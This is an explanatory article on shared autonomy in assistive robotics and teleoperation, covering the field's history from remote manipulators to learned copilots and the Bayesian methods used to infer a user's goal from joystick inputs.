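# Shared Autonomy Between People and AI Systems: History, Main Formulations and Open Problems

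## What shared autonomy is and what it is made of

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous system act together towards something the person wants. The system is most often a robot, but it can also be a car that helps to steer or a video game that helps a player to aim. It usually has to infer the person's goal from their commands. Much of the research aims to help people with disabilities. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) sorted 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 by application, and assistive robots were the largest group with 49 papers, just ahead of general manipulation with 46.

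Suppose a person wants to fetch one of five objects on a table with a robot arm. They steer with a two-axis joystick (forward-back and left-right), but the arm's hand has six degrees of freedom, three for moving through space and three for rotating. The person knows which object they want, but the arm's software has no record of it. Gopinath and Argall (2020) used almost exactly this set-up in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, with eight subjects and a commercial assistive arm.

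### Why neither side does the job alone

A stick with two axes cannot command six movements at once, so designers divide the movements into modes, and the user presses a button to change which movements the stick controls. Gopinath and Argall's joystick needed five modes. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used three modes of two movements each. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) reports six modes for a one-dimensional device, which a person with little arm movement might use.

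In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) had six able-bodied novices use a robot arm to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. The participants spent 17.4% of their time changing modes while the arm stood still, though this figure counts any pause around a switch, so some of it may be time spent just thinking. The sample was small, but participants did not get significantly faster even after half an hour of practice and more than 100 switches each. The researchers also interviewed three people who used such an arm at home every day, and they too complained about mode switching. They often gave up on tasks like eating and left them to their caregivers.

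Poor grasping is a much weaker reason not to let a robot arm do everything than it was until recently. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen, 2026), a general-purpose AI model commanded robot arms directly, with no training on the tasks, and succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials. Poor results still occur. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements on two tasks, stacking cups and lifting a pen out of a cup. The model alone succeeded 8.3% of the time, thirteen people steering by hand over a webcam succeeded 34.5% of the time, and the best combination of person and model reached 77.4%. But this was one model on two tasks that it mostly failed, and a better model would presumably narrow the gap.

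The safer argument against full autonomy is that a robot may not know what the person wants, rather than that it may grasp badly. Javdani and colleagues put three bites of food on a plate and had people line up a robot's fork with the one they wanted, under several kinds of control. In the fully autonomous condition, the robot picked the bite. This was the fastest condition, but the 22 people in the analysis tended to rank slow, laborious direct control higher, though the difference was not significant. One of them complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

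That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody told the robot about the marshmallow. One word would have fixed the problem, and robots now follow verbal instructions well. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid connected to OpenAI's model GPT Astra fetched medicine from a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen after a person asked for it. Language is a serious alternative to the joystick when a person can state the goal in a sentence.

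Many goals are hard to describe in a sentence. Javdani and colleagues' examples are exactly where to set an object down and how large a bite to cut. People also change their goals along the way. Some of Herlant and colleagues' participants changed their minds mid-motion about where to grip an object. And some people want to steer, and would even if the robot were perfect. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* cites an earlier study in which powered-wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries preferred to keep as much control as they could.

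### The working parts

Surveys divide these systems into slightly different parts. Hagenow and colleagues list the person's input, the robot's autonomy and a rule for combining them. *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) lists intent detection, arbitration and feedback to the person. Arbitration is the rule for combining, so together the lists give five parts. Gopinath and Argall's system illustrates how a single push on the joystick passes through all five.

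The person's input comes first. The person tilts the stick left, which in the current mode means "move the hand left". Other systems read muscle signals, brain activity or the force a person applies to a handle. Input from all these devices tends to carry little information. A two-axis stick gives two numbers at a time, and both are zero whenever the person rests or changes mode.

Next, the system infers a goal. Each of the five objects starts with a probability of one in five. An object's probability rises if the person's command moves the hand towards it, if the person turns the hand the way the system would turn it for that object, and if the hand is already close. When the person stops moving the stick, the probabilities gradually return towards one in five, so old evidence counts for less.

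The system then computes an assisting action, the movement it would make if the leading object were the right one. In this design, the leading object attracts the hand and the others repel it. Modes do not restrict the assisting action, so it can rotate the hand for a grasp while the person is still pushing left, which accounts for much of the practical gain.

Arbitration determines how much weight the person's input and the assisting action each get. Losey and colleagues draw it as a knob. Gopinath and Argall used a weighted average in which the system's share depends on the probability of the most likely object. With five objects, the share stays at zero up to a probability of 0.24, then rises to its maximum of 0.7 at 0.28. These thresholds are low, since five equally likely objects would each have a probability of 0.2, so a slight lean towards one object gives the system most of the control.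 Averaged over the trials, however, the system's share was only about a quarter. No setting is obviously right. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a trade-off in which too little assistance leaves the person with the work and too much erodes their sense of control.

The last part is feedback. The person watches the arm move, or feels a force through the handle, and pushes again, partly in response to the assistance. In an earlier experiment by Javdani and colleagues, ten people grasped objects with an arm that helped from the start. Some learned to let the arm do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while others kept pushing against it. Even if both groups were reaching for the same cup, their joystick records would look quite different.

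### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most formal work on shared autonomy borrows its terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions. The notation here follows Javdani and colleagues.

The state $x$ is everything about the scene that affects what happens next. For the joystick user, it is the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects. An action is what an actor does at one moment. The person's action $u$ is the joystick command, and the system's action $a$ is a movement of the hand. A transition rule $T(x' \mid x, u, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $x'$, given the current state and both actions.

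A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Someone who wants the leftmost cup has a policy of mostly pushing left until the hand is over it. A cost function scores states and actions by how bad they are for the person, and a reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed. For grasping and feeding, Javdani and colleagues wrote a very simple cost by hand. If $d$ is the distance from the hand to the place where it should end up, each step costs

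$$C = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } d > \delta \\ c\,d/\delta & \text{if } d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

where $c$ and $\delta$ are fixed numbers. Far from the cup every step costs the same, and within the distance $\delta$ the cost shrinks to zero. They chose this shape because people move fast while the hand is far away and slow down to line it up.

States, actions, a transition rule and a cost function make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions and not on how the hand got there. If the system had the goal $g$, the rest would be computation. It would look for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected total cost from the present state onwards, a quantity called the cost-to-go:

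$$V_g(x) = \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C_g(x_t, u_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The full state is the pair $(x, g)$. A camera can measure $x$, but no sensor can measure the goal $g$, so the goal is a hidden state. The system instead keeps a belief, which is a list of probabilities over the goals the person might have. Before the first push, the belief is 0.2 for each of the five objects. After a push to the left, it might be 0.45 for each of two cups on that side, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other three objects. A decision process with a hidden part is called partially observable, and its policy has to choose actions from the belief because the system cannot observe the full state.

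To keep this manageable, Javdani and colleagues assume that the person holds one goal throughout and acts as if no help were coming. Neither assumption is quite true. Herlant's participants changed their minds, and the people who learned to let the arm work were clearly counting on its help.

### What lies on either side

Shared autonomy lies between direct teleoperation, in which a person controls every movement of a robot arm with a joystick, and full autonomy, in which the arm operates without input from the person during the task.

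Two other arrangements also divide control between the person and the system. Under supervisory control, the person issues high-level commands, for instance by tapping the blue cup on a screen, and watches while the arm works out the movements. Under traded control, the person and the system take turns. The joystick user might bring the hand near the cup, press a button, let the arm grasp it and then take over again. In shared autonomy in the strict sense, both act at once. Older usage was looser, and Hagenow and colleagues note that it counted shared and traded control as types of supervisory control.

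These categories overlap in practice. The kitchen humanoid is about as autonomous as robots get, yet a person still sets its goal with a request, which is close to supervision. Zhou and colleagues present their system as shared autonomy, but the version that scored 77.4% on physical tasks uses traded control, because the person has full control whenever the stick moves and the model has full control otherwise. Each turn can be as short as a fifteenth of a second. Averaging the two commands equally scored 64.3% on the same tasks. In simulation, the best method was a rule that gives the model more weight when its direction agrees more closely with the person's.

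*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two ways of driving a telepresence robot, shared control and a button that switches between manual and autonomous driving, and found similar outcomes. Labels such as "shared control" describe how a system works, but they are a poor guide to which system will work better.

Mixing the two sources of control can reduce a person's effort even when it does little to improve performance. In the wheelchair trials of *CoNav Chair* (2025), autonomous driving produced 158 collisions, manual driving 27 and shared control 18. The difference between 27 and 18 was not significant, but people were in control for about a quarter as much of the drive in shared mode as in manual mode.

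Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as shared autonomy. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, require that the person and the AI control the same system through a common interface. This excludes a map application that suggests a destination, because it does not control the steering. It also excludes a person and a robot wrapping presents at one table, each with their own hands, although Javdani and colleagues treat that case as shared autonomy. The example of the joystick and the arm meets both definitions.

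### Shared control and shared autonomy

The field has two names for its subject, "shared control" from the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" from about twenty years later. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed to give them separate meanings. In both cases a rule combines the person's command $u_h$ with the system's command $u_a$, often as a weighted average:

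$$u = \alpha\, u_a + (1-\alpha)\, u_h$$

Here $\alpha$ is the system's share of control, from 0 to 1. Under shared control, a person sets $\alpha$, either in advance or by hand during the task, whereas under shared autonomy the system adjusts $\alpha$ itself, based on what it infers about the person or the surroundings.

The distinction is clear enough, but researchers often ignore it. Gopinath and Argall's system changes its share of control as its belief changes, which makes it shared autonomy by this definition, but they call it a shared control robot. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* gives "shared control" as another name for shared autonomy. Selvaggio drew the distinction in 2021, but the 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues uses the terms interchangeably, on the grounds that the two bodies of work have similar foundations and overlap in practice.

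### What the system has to go on

In the feeding study, the camera sometimes recorded a bite of food in slightly the wrong place. People saw the error and steered the fork to where the food really was, but the assistance kept moving it back. Its model of the person allowed for imprecise steering towards the recorded location, but not for accurate steering towards a different spot. A slip of the thumb could have produced much the same signal as a deliberate correction.

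The system observes a person's actions but not what the person wants. Those actions result from both wants and errors, and observation alone provably cannot separate the two.

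## How the field grew, from remote handling to learned assistants

The first remote manipulators copied the movements of an operator's hand on the other side of a wall, and the engineering problem was to copy them well. The machines had no model of what the operator wanted. Engineers added computers when copying was no longer enough, first because signals took too long to arrive, and later because operators had too few controls or had to manage too many robots.

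### Arms behind a shielded wall

In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois needed to handle radioactive material from behind thick shielding. They built an electric arm with a separate switch for each motion. A general-purpose manipulator needs at least seven motions, one for each of the six degrees of freedom and one for gripping. Goertz (1961) recalled in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that operators of the arm worked largely by trial and error. The twist control reversed direction, relative to the operator, when the tongs swung round to the far side.

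Goertz's answer was a pair of matching arms. The operator moved one, the "master", and the other, the "slave", repeated the movement behind the shield. Forces also travelled back, so the operator could feel what the remote arm touched, which Goertz thought essential. He described manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in", and an arm that does not yield on contact hits hard in each collision.

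Argonne estimated that the paired arms did most laboratory jobs about ten times as fast as the switches. An aerospace medical laboratory found that the arms were still about eight times slower than bare hands. Goertz considered even that figure optimistic, because the testers had chosen only jobs the arms could do.

Steering an assistive arm by stepping through joystick modes is somewhat like using Goertz's switches. The paired arms don't help someone who cannot move a master arm through the whole motion, so software has to supply some of the missing movements.

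### Delay and the supervised robot

The mechanical linkages kept the operator close to the work. Goertz also developed electrical couplings, which removed that limit and, according to *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016), laid the foundations of modern remote manipulation. Over long enough distances, however, the signal delay becomes noticeable. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back.

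Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted an artificial delay between the two arms to find out how it affects an operator. Without instruction, most operators adopted the same strategy of making a move, stopping to wait for the result, and then moving again. This strategy works but is slow. A later MIT study, using an arm with six degrees of freedom, confirmed that completion time rose linearly with the number of waits. Delay hurt performance most in the parts of a task that needed precision. At lunar distance, a job with 20 waits would include at least 50 seconds of waiting.

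Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the remote site to make limited decisions while a person on Earth supervised. This can help even without a signal delay, because a local computer can react to a slipping object faster than a distant operator can. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the idea in a simulation where an operator called up automatic programs one after another. The results suggested an advantage on tasks that were hard to do by direct control.

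By the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks at MIT was building a physical version called SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the robot's hand on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program with dedicated buttons. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go and started another turn. If not, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

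The operator programmed the goal into SUPERMAN, so the system did not have to infer it. Programming is worth the effort for removing a hundred nuts, but not for picking up a cup once.

### Who decides

A different approach had already appeared at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Hagenow and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to an autonomous control subsystem developed there in the early 1970s. By their account, these systems observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable control actions. If so, goal inference is as old as the term, although it took about forty years to become a standard method.

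Researchers also needed terms for how a person and a computer could divide the work. The MIT group distinguished sharing control from trading it. In its account, a computer that shares control can relieve the operator of effort or extend what the operator can do, while one that takes control in a trade can replace the operator or serve as a backup.

The best-known scheme came from undersea work, where divers were reaching their depth limits and death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation:

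- At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
- At levels 2 to 4, the computer works out the options, then also suggests one, then selects one itself, but the person still decides whether to act on it.
- At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time.
- At levels 7 to 9 the computer does the whole job. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it judges a report necessary at level 9.
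- At level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale suits decisions made one at a time, such as whether to close a valve, but fits a shared joystick poorly. A robot arm that averages its own movement with the person's many times a second never proposes an action or waits for approval, so it is hard to assign it a level. The scale also mixes two questions, who decides and who is informed, which a designer might want to settle separately.

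In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. People who merely watch a machine tend to lose track of what is happening and then perform badly when they have to take over. This is a reason to share control even when the automation is good.

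### Potential fields and virtual fixtures

Two inventions from the 1980s and 1990s gave designers simple ways to correct a command while the person was still giving it. Hagenow and colleagues point out that neither inventor presented the idea as shared control.

Oussama Khatib published artificial potential fields in 1986 as a method for keeping robots away from obstacles in real time. The goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. If $x$ is the position of the robot's hand, $x_g$ the goal and $\rho$ the distance to an obstacle, a typical field is

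$$U(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}k\,\|x-x_g\|^2 + \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\left(\dfrac{1}{\rho}-\dfrac{1}{\rho_0}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \rho_0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } \rho > \rho_0\end{cases}$$

Here $k$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the attraction and the repulsion, and the obstacle has no effect beyond the distance $\rho_0$. The robot follows the force $F=-\nabla U$, which points in the direction where $U$ decreases fastest. The repulsion grows very fast close to an obstacle, so the robot turns away before hitting it.

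The method's well-known weakness is that attraction and repulsion can cancel out, leaving the robot stuck short of its goal. A person with a joystick can steer it out of such a spot, so this flaw matters less in shared control than in full autonomy. Gopinath and Argall's arm, with its attracting and repelling objects, derives directly from this method.

Louis Rosenberg developed virtual fixtures at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s, in experiments where people put pegs into holes by remote control. He published a paper on the fixtures in 1993. A virtual fixture is a surface, tube or path that exists only in software. Niemeyer and colleagues repeat a comparison between virtual fixtures and a ruler, which lets people draw a line faster and straighter than they could freehand.

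A guiding fixture works by treating different parts of a command differently. Suppose the person commands a velocity $v$, and the unit vector $d$ points along the desired path. The software splits the command into a part along the path and a part across it, and shrinks the second:

$$v_{\parallel} = (v\cdot d)\,d, \qquad v_{\perp} = v - v_{\parallel}, \qquad v_{\text{out}} = v_{\parallel} + c\,v_{\perp}$$

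The number $c$ lies between 0 and 1. If a person's shaky push commands 4 cm per second along the path and 3 cm per second sideways, setting $c=0.2$ keeps the speed along the path at 4 cm per second and cuts the sideways speed to 0.6. At $c=0$ the arm cannot leave its line of travel, and at $c=1$ the fixture has no effect. A second type of fixture keeps the arm out of a forbidden region. At the boundary, the software removes only the part of the command that points into the region, so the person can still slide the arm along the surface or back away.

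Other fixtures apply force through the handle without changing the command, so the person can feel the guidance and override it if the force is weak enough. France's atomic energy commission gave one of its nuclear manipulators similar aids, including software jigs and virtual walls. Hagenow and colleagues cite a surgical system that uses fixtures to guide the needle during suturing.

If the designer knows the task in advance, as they may plausibly do for a planned incision, a potential field or virtual fixture does not have to infer anything. But when the person could be reaching for any of five objects on a table, someone or something has to choose which fixture to switch on, and a fixture that guides the person toward the wrong one will resist them throughout the movement.

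### The first "shared autonomy"

In 1993 the German experiment ROTEX, aboard the Space Shuttle *Columbia*, became the first telerobotic system in space. The round trip for a command and its result took six to seven seconds, too long for operators on the ground to feel forces through a handle. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, the operators instead worked with a simulation that left out the delay, so it showed what the real robot was about to do. They tested and adjusted a task in the simulation, then uploaded it with the relevant sensor signals and settings. The robot made the fine corrections using its own sensors.

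The ROTEX team had described this arrangement as "shared autonomy" in a 1992 paper, one of the earliest uses of the term in robotics that Hagenow and colleagues found. The robot contributed local, sensor-based control, for example while turning a shaft, so the term originally described something quite close to supervisory control. A robot hand from 1994 looks more like today's systems, because a person gave simplified commands and automatic routines moved the individual fingers.

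The amount of autonomy these systems needed depended heavily on the delay. A later German robot, ROKVISS, operated outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010 over a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. That was short enough for operators on the ground to feel the forces directly.

In 1999, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur set out to let people drive remote vehicles without steering continuously, and eventually manage several at once. In their "collaborative control", the robot's software sent the operator questions when it was unsure, much as someone might consult an expert. If no answer came, the robot carried on with its own plan. Earlier systems had mostly relied on the person to start an exchange. On complicated tasks, the robot's frequent questions could become a burden for the operator.

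### Goals, learning and generative models

After 2010, goal inference became a central method. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described an influential example, policy blending, in 2013. The robot infers the person's most likely goal from their movements so far and adds its own movement towards that goal.

Around 2018, researchers began using deep learning to train copilots that correct a person's commands without a hand-written list of goals. By 2020, others were using neural networks to turn input from two joystick axes into a range of robot arm movements.

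Starting in 2023, researchers adapted diffusion models, which are used in many image generators, to shared autonomy. These models turn a clumsy command into one that a competent operator might have given, a little like removing noise from a picture.

The older methods remained in use. Among the papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 14 used virtual fixtures and 10 used generative models.

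### One idea in several vocabularies

Research on shared autonomy is published across several fields. Roboticists publish at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), at IROS, another large robotics conference, and in journals such as *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. Human-robot interaction has its own conference, and surgical robotics has specialised meetings. Endsley and Kaber published in the journal *Ergonomics*, and Cimolino and Graham at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

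These communities often build similar things under different names. A car that nudges the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane has a "lane-keeping assistant", part of an "advanced driving assistance system". The video game *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe* does much the same for players about to leave the track, and game designers discuss such help under "player balancing" and "input automation". Similar help for a surgeon might be called a "virtual fixture". A human-factors researcher studying any of these would probably ask about workload, situation awareness and the level of automation.

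Cimolino and Graham tried to give designers a common language. They compared 55 systems from games, driving, creativity support, mobility assistance, telerobotics and surgery on four points: the AI's role, who supervises whom, how the person and the AI influence each other, and whether the system combines their commands or selects one.

Mobility and driving systems differ in who supervises whom. In all nine mobility systems surveyed, mostly powered wheelchairs, the AI supervises the person and steps in when, for instance, a collision is likely. The AI has that role in only one of the nine driving systems, while in four the person supervises the AI. A method that works well on a wheelchair may therefore transfer badly to a car, because the person's job is close to the opposite.

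### From robot arms to AI alignment

Research on remote manipulation was connected to AI research early on. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Much later, the field also became connected to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

Dragan's career illustrates that connection. Dragan worked on policy blending with Srinivasa at Carnegie Mellon University and then became a professor at Berkeley. There, Dragan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell wrote the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games, which model help as a game in which only the person knows the shared reward. In 2024 Dragan began leading AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

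In both alignment and shared autonomy, the system must help a person whose goal it cannot observe directly. But assistance games in alignment research draw at least as much on inverse reinforcement learning as on assistive robotics. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method from AI research for inferring a reward function from behaviour, is older than policy blending. It would therefore be too strong to say that alignment research grew out of assistive robotics.

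The stakes and safeguards also differ. The joystick user is choosing among five objects and can correct the system within a second. Much of the worry in alignment concerns systems whose possible goals nobody can list, and which people might not be able to correct in time.

### The field from 2020 to 2024

To survey recent work, Hagenow and colleagues searched five years of papers in three general robotics venues: ICRA, *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* and *Science Robotics*. They found 405 papers and kept 195 after removing workshop papers, surveys and papers that mentioned the subject only as related or future work.

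Medical robotics had 35 papers, the third most after assistive robotics and general manipulation. Navigation had 20, drones 11, and space robotics, which motivated much of the early work, 8. These figures probably understate the amount of work on surgery and perhaps driving, since researchers in specialised areas often publish elsewhere.

Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common inputs, used in 54 papers, followed by devices that give feedback through touch, used in 44. Only four papers used language, three of them from 2024, and that count would surely be higher now.

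Hagenow and colleagues also sorted the papers by the main benefit to the person:

| Main benefit | Papers | Typical design |
|---|---:|---|
| Better input | 111 | The system refines imprecise commands |
| Less input | 43 | The person controls a few movements and the system controls the rest |
| Less time | 31 | The robot works alone and calls for help when needed |
| More output | 10 | One person directs several robots |

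"Less time" means the person can look away and do something else, whereas "less input" still requires their attention. Many systems offer more than one benefit, so placing each paper in a single row took some judgement. The last row covers a problem close to the one Fong took up in 1999. Hagenow and colleagues attribute the small number of papers in that row to the practical difficulty of needing a fleet of robots, and they expect more as hardware becomes easier to get.

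The technical methods were more varied, and a paper could count under several of them. Optimisation was the most common, with 41 papers. The software typically searches for the movement that best meets a stated aim, such as staying close to the person's command while avoiding a collision. Blending the person's command with the software's appeared in 32 papers, and compliance control, which regulates how softly a robot gives way to a push, appeared in 24. Reinforcement learning appeared in 20, 8 of them from 2024, up from 2 in 2023.

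Twenty-two papers, about one in nine, used methods that explicitly infer the person's intentions or goals. The true share is likely higher, since some of the learning and probabilistic methods also estimate what the person wants. But a lot of shared control works without such an estimate. A filter can keep a drone from hitting a wall, and a controller can steady a surgeon's trembling hand, whatever the person's goal is.

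## Inferring a person's goal from their inputs

Most systems that estimate a person's goal use the same method. The designer lists the goals the person might have, writes a cost function for each, and assumes that the person usually, but not always, picks inputs that keep the cost low. The software can then calculate how likely each input is under each goal and update its belief about the person's goal with Bayes' rule. This method is more than a decade old and still in use. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), for example, describes a system that repeats this update at every time step.

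### The noisily rational person

If people steered perfectly, a single push away from the cup would rule out the cup for good. Real people slip, so the designer needs a model that leaves room for mistakes. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which calls the model widely used in the field, writes it with a reward function $R$:

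$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(u, x, g)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta R(u', x, g)\big)}$$

The reward is the progress an input makes towards the goal $g$, minus the effort it takes. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses high-reward inputs. At $\beta = 0$ every input is equally likely, so the inputs carry no information about the goal. When $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks the best input. In this model mistakes are random, although people also err in systematic ways.

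### From one push to a whole movement

Scoring each push by its immediate progress can misjudge the goal, because a person reaching for a cup behind a box may first have to move away from the cup. Javdani and colleagues therefore use maximum entropy inverse optimal control, a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. Optimal control computes behaviour from costs, and inverse optimal control infers costs or goals from behaviour. The method is called "maximum entropy" because of how Ziebart derived the model, which was to look for the predictions that do least badly in the worst case. The resulting model applies the same exponential rule to whole movements.

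Javdani and colleagues write a movement as a sequence of states and inputs, $\xi = (x_0, u_0, \dots, x_T, u_T)$, and add up the costs along it to get $C_g(\xi)$. The probability of the sequence falls exponentially with that total:

$$p(\xi \mid g) = \frac{\exp(-C_g(\xi))}{\int \exp(-C_g(\xi'))\, d\xi'}$$

The denominator is the hard part, because it covers every sequence the person could have produced. Since the costs simply add up, the software can work backwards from the end of the movement, one step at a time:

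$$\tilde Q_{g,t}(x,u) = C_g(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V_{g,t+1}(x')\big]$$

$$\tilde V_{g,t}(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_u \tilde Q_{g,t}(x,u) = -\log \int \exp\big(-\tilde Q_{g,t}(x,u)\big)\, du$$

These are "soft" versions of the cost-to-go. $\tilde Q$ is the cost of giving input $u$ now and then carrying on in the same noisy way, and $\tilde V$ is the cost before the person has chosen an input. The softmin behaves like an ordinary minimum when one option is much cheaper than the rest, so the softmin of 1 and 10 is very nearly 1. When several options are about equally good, it comes out lower than any of them. The probability of a single input is then

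$$\pi_t(u \mid x, g) = \exp\big(\tilde V_{g,t}(x) - \tilde Q_{g,t}(x,u)\big)$$

For a robot arm, which moves continuously, the soft quantities take too long to compute. Javdani and colleagues replace them with the ordinary costs-to-go $V_g$ and $Q_g$, an approximation they take from Dragan and Srinivasa. The exponent $V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)$ is then minus the extra cost of a push compared with the best possible push. With their hand-written cost function, the system can run at 50 updates a second.

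Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a belief over the goals:

$$b_t(g) = \frac{p(g)\,L_t(g)}{\sum_{h} p(h)\,L_t(h)}$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$ at time $t$, $L_t(g)$ is the probability of the movement so far if $g$ is the goal, and $p(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the person touches the stick. The sum runs over every goal $h$ on the list.

### How sure to be

Suppose a cup and a bowl are equally likely to be the person's goal at first, and the excess cost of each push is 0.5 higher if the person wants the bowl than if they want the cup. Each push is then $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely if they want the cup as if they want the bowl. Three pushes multiply the odds in favor of the cup by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, which gives the cup a probability of $4.48/5.48 \approx 0.82$.

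Now suppose the designer assumes the person is twice as reliable and doubles $\beta$ from 1 to 2. Each push is then $e^1$ times as likely under "cup" as under the other goal, and the same three pushes raise the probability of "cup" to about 0.95.

| Pushes | Cup, at a ratio of $e^{0.5}$ | Cup, at a ratio of $e^{1}$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

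The person's inputs are the same in both columns. Doubling the assumed reliability $\beta$ has the same effect as counting every push twice, so a confidence of 95% means little unless $\beta$ is about right. A system that starts helping when its confidence reaches 0.8 would start after three pushes in one column and two in the other.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) note in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that earlier methods typically set $\beta$ to 1. The value 1 is arbitrary because $\beta$ multiplies the cost. If the cost is a distance, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres has the same effect as making $\beta$ a hundred times larger.

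A better way is to fit $\beta$ to data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,968 recorded cursor movements whose goals were known. The cost function was 0.7 times the error in the input's direction plus 0.3 times the error in its size, and the best fit was $\beta = 10$. A calibration step then adjusted the probabilities to match how often the predictions were right. On 194 other movements, the system identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. These numbers depend on who is steering, and a $\beta$ fitted to people with steady hands would presumably make the system overconfident about the goals of someone with a tremor.

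A system can also take a long time to become confident about a person's goal. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding study, a method that waited for a confident prediction took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold. This delay is a good reason to look for ways to help while the system is still uncertain about the goal.

The multiplication can also cause overconfidence because it treats every joystick reading as independent evidence. If a person slips for half a second, a system that reads the joystick 50 times a second may count that one mistake 25 times.

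The same calculation can use other signals. If a designer can estimate how often people look at the cup when they want the cup, the system can update the odds of each goal from a glance just as it does from a push. Muscle signals also work in principle, but *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes them as noisy and highly variable, both between people and within one person. It suggests combining several signals and continually recalibrating for each user.

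### When people change their minds

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) examined Javdani and colleagues' method as a system that the user has to steer, and found that it acts as an integrator, which means it keeps adding up past inputs. This makes it slow to respond when the user changes goals. In the example above, someone who pushes 20 times towards the cup and then decides on the bowl needs 20 pushes towards the bowl just to bring the belief back to even. The lag has no upper limit because it grows with every push towards the old goal.

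Old evidence therefore has to fade or stop accumulating. In Gopinath and Argall's system, the probabilities drift back towards equal when the person rests. Another fix is to cap the belief. With a cap of 0.95 and a ratio of $e^{0.5}$, about six opposing pushes would undo even a very long movement towards the cup.

### The self-confirmation trap

Some methods infer the goal only from where the robot's hand started and where it is now. This works in direct teleoperation, because the person caused all of the motion. With assistance, it creates a feedback loop, because motion caused by the system is counted as evidence of the person's goal.

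Suppose the system puts the probability that the person wants the cup at 0.55 and moves the hand a little towards it. The path now looks like an efficient route to the cup, so the probability rises and the system helps more strongly. After a few rounds the probability is close to 1, although the person may not have touched the stick since the first push.

Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the person's inputs:

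$$p(\xi \mid g) = \prod_t \pi_t(u_t \mid x_t, g)$$

The formula does not include the system's own action $a_t$. If the assistance moves the hand towards the cup, that movement is not evidence that the person wants the cup.

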